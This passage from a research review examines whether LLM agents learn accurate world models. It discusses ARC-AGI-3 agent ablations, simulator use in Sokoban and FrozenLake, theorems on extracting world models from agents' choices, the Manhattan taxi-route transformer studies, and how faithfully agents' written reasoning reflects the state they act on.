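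Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took this design apart in July to see which components help. The study compared four versions, each adding something to the one before:

- The textual version keeps a written description of the rules. It can run short scripts but does not have to maintain a simulator.
- The executable version must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and code that plans with it.
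- The simplification version receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version also has programs that replay every recorded attempt in the simulator. The predicted screen must match the recorded one in every cell of a 64×64 grid, at every step.

For the faulty Sokoban agent, a replay would fail at the first push, because its program would draw the player at (2,2), while the record has the player at (3,2). The agent could no longer overlook the error by planning from the new board. But a program with the false rule about pulling would pass, as long as the record contained no step directly away from a box. More generally, Rodionov notes that a match shows only that the program fits what the agent has already seen.

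The table gives the average official score, out of 100, on the public games. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

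By itself, writing the theory as a program raised the score in one setting, made almost no difference in another and lowered it in both GPT-5.5 settings. Simplification added 3 to 8 points in three settings but lowered the score by 3 points in the weakest, where an agent may not yet have a stable theory to simplify. Verification scored highest in every setting, 0.6 to 6.8 points above the next-best version, but used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version.

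Each agent played each game once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The verification version also included templates and a fixed program structure, so the replay check may not be the only cause of its better results. The choice of model and effort often affected results more than the choice of version. GPT-5.5 scored far higher here than the 0.43% it got in ARC Prize's own test, but that test used harder, non-public games and a different setup.

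With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, even the textual version completed all 183 levels, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 96.0, against 98.8 for verification. A strong model may therefore make enough comparisons without being told to. Rodionov suggests that such agents notice the decisive clues themselves or write their own checks when unsure, but did not test this. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released after the games became public, so it may have seen some of them in training.

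Agents with verification still got stuck on wrong ideas, which Rodionov calls tunnel vision. In one game, using GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the verification agent scored 4.8, while the simplification version scored 100. In another run, excluded from the study because a computer restart had interrupted that round of tests, the agent took 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. Rodionov then added a prompt that asked agents that kept failing what evidence they had overlooked and what they would do differently. The average score rose from 74.8 to 82.0, but a faster connection to the game may have contributed.

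The replay check also reveals errors in the agent's program only after the fact, when a bad move may already have ruined a level. Rodionov's verification agents had a tool that predicted each result, made one real move and stopped the plan at the first mismatch. Their instructions never mentioned the tool, so the study does not show how much it would help.

An agent can check a theory without a simulator. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas with a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. The file of rejected rules could keep the agent from returning to a theory it has already refuted. The system was built on an open model without training on the test games, and it scored 75.6 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder credits many design choices together, so we can't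 tell how much the files contributed.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of the environment, so they did not have to build a world model themselves. Before acting, a model could try any move in the copy and see its exact result. The tasks were Sokoban, FrozenLake, indoor navigation and robot arm control. The table gives average results in percent for five of the models.

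| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and two improved slightly. GPT-5's success rate rose in the two games where mistakes are irreversible, from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The Sokoban percentages are consistent with a test of 64 puzzles, which would make the improvement about five puzzles. GPT-5-mini used the simulator in 88% of its Sokoban games and won none of them.

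The researchers also instructed models to simulate every action before taking it, and average success fell further in all four tasks. Attempts with more simulator calls were less often successful. Models may call the simulator more often when a puzzle is difficult, so this doesn't prove that the calls did harm. But the transcripts show models going in loops and repeatedly replanning without making progress.

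Qian and colleagues found that models tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. They suggest that an agent should instead propose several explanations, simulate each one and keep the one that best matches what it sees. This would help with the second condition, because it directs the agent to cases where its explanations lead to different predictions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 examples of correct simulator use made it consult the simulator more often, but raised its FrozenLake success only from 45% to 48%.

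These models are now old, and the newest ones may use a simulator better. Li and colleagues' WebShop agents did benefit from a less accurate world model, but the researchers had decided when the agents should consult it and what they should do with its output. Qian and colleagues' models had to make both decisions themselves.

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* tests the whole process of discovery on a simpler problem. The agent has to work out a hidden automaton, a machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. It can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct, so it can always check whether its theory is false. Reasoning models outperformed other models, but performance fell sharply as the automaton grew, and classic algorithms for the same problem did much better. The agents chose uninformative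 questions, failed to combine the answers, and built poor hypotheses from them.

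## What behaviour and written reasoning reveal about a world model

Researchers cannot see an agent's world model, so they have to infer it. Shu and colleagues took failures on harder boards to mean that the model was false. Other researchers take success to mean that a model is accurate, or treat an agent's written predictions as a record of the model it uses. If these inferences are unreliable, "wrong world model" may only describe a drop in success rates.

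### From success to an accurate model

A simple script can win every unseen ALFWorld game with hardly any world model, so success at one kind of task is little evidence of an accurate world model. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide range of long goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment's transitions. The model need not be a separate component, and anyone can extract it by giving the agent goals and observing its choices.

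A goal in the theorem is a sequence of conditions, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n, meaning its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

An agent's choices can reveal whether it has learned that a step on slippery ice succeeds with probability 0.7. Suppose the agent chooses between two goals with its first move. If it goes Left, the step must then succeed at most k times in ten tries. If it goes Right, the step must succeed more than k times. When k = 6, the second goal is more likely to be met (65%), so a competent agent goes Right. When k = 7, the first is more likely (62%), so it goes Left. We can infer a probability of about 0.7 from where the agent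 switches, without asking it to predict anything.

For a transition with true probability P, the error of the extracted estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Halving the bound takes about four times the depth. When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n. The guarantee can be too loose to cover rare transitions. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may know nothing about an accident that happens once in a hundred tries.

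In a game without chance, P is 0 or 1, so the bound is zero. This is less surprising given that the theorem concerns agents that always act the same way in the same situation. Without chance, such an agent either always or never achieves a given goal, so any failure rate below 1 means it achieves every achievable goal.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and that the agent sees the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which is true in Maze because the player can always walk back, but not in Sokoban, because some pushes cannot be undone.

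*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of these assumptions. The result also holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin could qualify. The result also holds for agents that see only part of the state, as long as the goals refer to the real states. Such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying environment at all.

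#### Why narrow success escapes the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern only the next step. Its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because the same choices can be optimal whatever a given probability is.

Even long plans can fail to reveal a wrong world model if the goal is always of the same kind. In Sokoban, the agent always has to put the boxes on the goals, and the faulty agent can do that on the small board while wrongly believing that the player stays put during a push. A different goal would expose this belief. Suppose the agent can choose between two goals: start with Up and stay put at its next push, or start with Left and follow the box at its next push. (Going Up from (2,2) only bumps into a wall.) An agent that knows the rules starts with Left because the other goal is impossible, while the faulty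 agent starts with Up because it expects to stay put.

Richens and colleagues point out that the extraction procedure recovers an agent's own model, right or wrong, if we assume that the agent plans competently with that model rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. The procedure can therefore also reveal false beliefs.

For the proof to hold, the agent needs to master only a small set of either-or goals like the one about the ice. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the extracted models were accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But Shu and colleagues' tests do not include such either-or goals, so a high success rate in those tests would not prove that an agent had an accurate model.

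Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, extend the theorem to agents that are competent with only some actions in some states. They call a state and an action "afforded" if the action's real result is close to the intended one. For example, picking up a block is afforded when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance by up to ζ, and it may miss even this standard on a share δ of its tasks. The theorem then gives a typical error of

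φ = ½ · √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ),

and the probability that the error exceeds φ by ε or more is at most ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.055, and an error above 0.155 has a probability of less than 0.1%.

This guarantee covers only the afforded pairs. If the agent expects the wrong result from an action in some state, that action is not afforded there, so the theorem does not cover the transitions the agent is wrong about. An agent can therefore perform its tasks reliably and still have false beliefs about everything those tasks don't require.

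Both theorems show that a model can be extracted from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for agents given new goals in a familiar environment. Combining it with earlier work, they conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to the environment itself.

### From failure to a wrong model

The best-known attempt to infer a wrong world model from failure used taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on directions for rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The training data contained only these rides, not the real map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

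They trained networks on three kinds of ride: shortest routes, "noisy" shortest routes (calculated after randomly changing the length of each street) and random walks. All the networks appeared to perform very well. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, 96–99% of their complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

#### Two tests and a game of Connect-4

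Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to explain why making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is legal unless its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

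They propose two better tests, which look at longer continuations:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. In this game, a disk in column 1 and then one in column 2 leave the same columns open as the reverse order.
- The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that tell them apart. On a board with six rows, suppose column 1 holds three disks in one game and none in another. Four more disks in column 1 are legal only in the second game, but any shorter run of disks there is legal in both.

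Because the random program allows every move after every history, it passes the compression test but fails the distinction test completely.

The table gives the taxi networks' results. A perfect score on either test is 1. The last two columns show how often the complete route was still valid after the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
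|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the networks' routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random. They concluded that the networks were far from having learned the street map.

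LLMs showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people could be seated, but when the clues left several arrangements open, it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction.

#### A good map and a lost driver

Both tests measure only a network's outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations inside the same random-walk network and found a faithful map.

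The researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. They could then identify the taxi's position on new rides by finding the closest pattern, which worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A simple classifier could also predict from the activations which intersection a move would lead to, and was right for 89.2% of moves from intersections left out of its training.

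Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so they also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. With the taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its real position and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections.

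Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, mostly within 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then makes a move that would be legal at that intersection. The map-drawing algorithm attached each move to the taxi's real position, so a network with a good map could still produce impossible streets.

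Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups are harmless. The taxi still makes a legal turn when the network places it at the wrong intersection, much as the faulty Sokoban agent pushes the box correctly even though it has its own position wrong.

The signal was weakest on long rides that were still far from their destination. Training rides started a median of 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map started 32 moves away. Detours made this worse by repeatedly forcing the taxi away from its destination. The compression test also led to such rides. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, but 94 of the pairs failed the test later, during the continuations.

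If the network fails because it loses track of its position, strengthening the pattern for the true position should help. The researchers did this after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with frequent detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The intervention removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test but only about a quarter of those with detours. It may have been too weak, or the network may have other problems, such as stopping before it reaches the destination.

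#### The networks trained on efficient routes

The reply does not hold for the other two networks. The table shows the share of intersections whose position could be read reliably, the share where editing the position usually worked, the share of moves whose next intersection could be read from the activations, and the share of intersections whose pattern gave exactly the right set of legal moves.

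| Training routes | Position readable | Position edits work | Next intersection readable | Legal moves correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% |

Both networks learned roughly which direction the destination was in, which helps to explain how they could find good routes without a good map. How accurately the taxi's position can be read from a network depends somewhat on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a trained classifier identified the position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged patterns. But edits based on the classifier changed the network's next move less often than edits based on the averaged patterns, so the network may not have been using much of the information the classifier found to guide the taxi.

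The network trained on shortest routes was therefore very good at its training task but had a poor map, as Shu and colleagues' claim would predict. The amount of training does not explain the difference between the two larger networks, because the noisy-route network processed about 8.4 billion tokens and the random-walk network only 4.7 billion. Variety is a more likely cause, because random walks constantly show what happens after a wrong turn and efficient routes rarely do. Interactive training may help Sokoban agents for a similar reason, by exposing them to positions that result from their own mistakes. However, the taxi networks learned by imitating routes, so they are not evidence that outcome reward strengthens false predictions.

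The random-walk network is a reason not to infer too much from the whole-plan agent's collapse on larger boards. That agent might know how pushes work but lose track of the player halfway through a long plan. Researchers could test this by giving it the true board at that point. An agent that had only lost track of the player should then continue correctly, while one with a false belief about pushing should make the same mistake at the next push.

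### From written reasoning to the model in use

An agent that plans in text writes down its predictions, so we can examine them. These predictions are evidence about the world model behind the agent's actions only if they are connected to that model.

#### Reasoning that fits any board

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between an agent's reasoning and its current situation. The agent writes fluent, varied text that would suit almost any board. They call this template collapse.

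Developers often monitor reasoning by its entropy, a measure of how varied it is. Wang and colleagues divide the total variety H(Z) of the reasoning Z into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning Z reveals about the input X, such as the board. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. The two add up to H(Z), the total variety of the reasoning. Suppose an agent has four stock sentences and sees two equally common boards. If it picks among all four sentences at random on either board, H(Z) and H(Z | X) are both 2 bits, and the mutual information is zero. If it picks at random between two of the sentences on one board and between the other two on the other board, H(Z) is still 2 bits, but H(Z | X) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. The usual check measures only H(Z | X), which is higher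 for the agent that ignores the board.

To estimate the mutual information, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce each piece of reasoning from each input. They then guessed that the reasoning came from the input that made it most likely. With 64 inputs, this guess is right 1.6% of the time if the reasoning doesn't depend on the input.

During training, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, one version of it had a correlation of 0.39 with success, which is modest but stronger than the correlations of −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

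Wang and colleagues blame inputs on which all attempts earn similar rewards, because these provide little information about which reasoning works. Training often also includes terms that keep the model close to its original version or keep its text varied, and these apply equally strongly to every input. When the rewards barely differ, these terms dominate the update and make the model's reasoning more similar across inputs. In Sokoban, a model trained only on the quarter of boards with the most varied rewards reached 21.1% success, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the least varied rewards, and its reasoning depended more on the board. Choosing boards with varied rewards at each update raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9%.

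Shu and colleagues' whole-plan agent may have started training under similar conditions. With a success rate of 3.3% and eight attempts per puzzle, about three quarters of the puzzles would have had no successful attempt at first, if all were equally hard. Template collapse may therefore also have contributed to the agent's poor results, although nobody has measured it in that agent. Receiving feedback does not prevent template collapse, which also occurred in *RAGEN-2*, where the agents mostly acted over several turns and received feedback between them.

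Template reasoning, meaning text that would fit any board, does not imply a false world model. It makes no specific prediction about the current board, and the agent may choose its move directly from the board. Success can also rise while the reasoning becomes less dependent on the board. In one *RAGEN-2* comparison, the researchers kept every board but trained only on each board's best and worst attempts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure of the reasoning's dependence on the board fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

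#### Training on the wrong reasoning

Valmeekam and colleagues trained some of their maze models on correct paths paired with searches from unrelated mazes. If the content of a search is what helps a model find the path, this training should have ruined its performance.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct searches | Searches from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
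| No loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Writing a search before the path helped a great deal, even when the search was swapped for one that described the wrong maze. Consistency seemed to matter more than describing the right maze. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped searches, accuracy fell as the swapped share grew, then rose again. They report largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been trained on ordinary text.

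*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It argues that reasoning tokens carry the intermediate state of a calculation from one step to the next, and that their role in the calculation can differ from their meaning in English. A model might therefore use the text to store intermediate results, even though a human reader sees only a search of the wrong maze.

These models had learned to ignore the content of a search, which most LLMs have not. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, models that kept a running total did far better when they could write out their reasoning, and writing unrelated numbers would probably not have helped. Content also mattered in SPA, where training on true states helped but training on the model's own mistaken predictions did not.

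#### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

A more direct method is to edit an agent's reasoning and watch what it does next. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents move files, some of which are locked. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed in whether one file was locked. The agents never moved the locked file when they used their own reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

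The reasoning therefore influenced the action, even when the reasoning contradicted the history. But changing only the sentences about whether the file was locked altered the action in just one pair. The rest of the reasoning may already have included the decision about whether to move the file. If so, the agent was following its written plan more than its written description of the state.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar separation in a grid world. Editing the reasoning strongly changed which action the agent preferred, but changes in the correctness of its stated beliefs explained only a small fraction of the changes in its choice of action. The agent's preference usually settled well before the reasoning ended, so some of the later text may justify a choice it had already made.

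### What a false written prediction proves

Suppose the faulty Sokoban agent writes that the player is still at (2,2) after the first push. To test whether this statement affects the plan, we could change it to (3,2), along with any reasoning that depends on it, and let the agent continue. If the agent now writes Left, Down, Right, the false position caused the extra step, and the original win was a spurious success. If it still writes Left, Down, Down, Right, the statement did not affect the plan.

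The second result would not rule out a false model. The same mistake might exist in the agent's activations, where editing the text does not change it. Or the agent might be repeating a route that often worked in training, without predicting positions. Edits to the activations, like those that moved the taxi, could help distinguish these cases. Correct predictions also do not establish that an agent uses them to plan, since it can describe every state accurately and choose its moves in some other way.

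This matters for the link between premises 5 and 6. If outcome reward makes a false statement more common, but the statement had no effect on the agent's actions, the agent does not become more likely to fail elsewhere.

Valmeekam and colleagues observed something close to this when they continued training the random-wall maze model with GRPO, rewarding correct solutions. The model had originally learned from correct searches. On the same type of maze, valid paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1% of attempts, while the share of those paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Successes with an invalid search thus grew from about 11% to 50% of all attempts, though not every invalid step is a false belief about the maze. The model also improved on two types of maze that were absent from its training. Its success rose from 40.8% to 63.7% on mazes without loops and from 62.1% to 91.2%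 on cave-like mazes. If we had judged the model by its text, we would have concluded that reward had strengthened bad reasoning and expected it to do worse in unfamiliar mazes.
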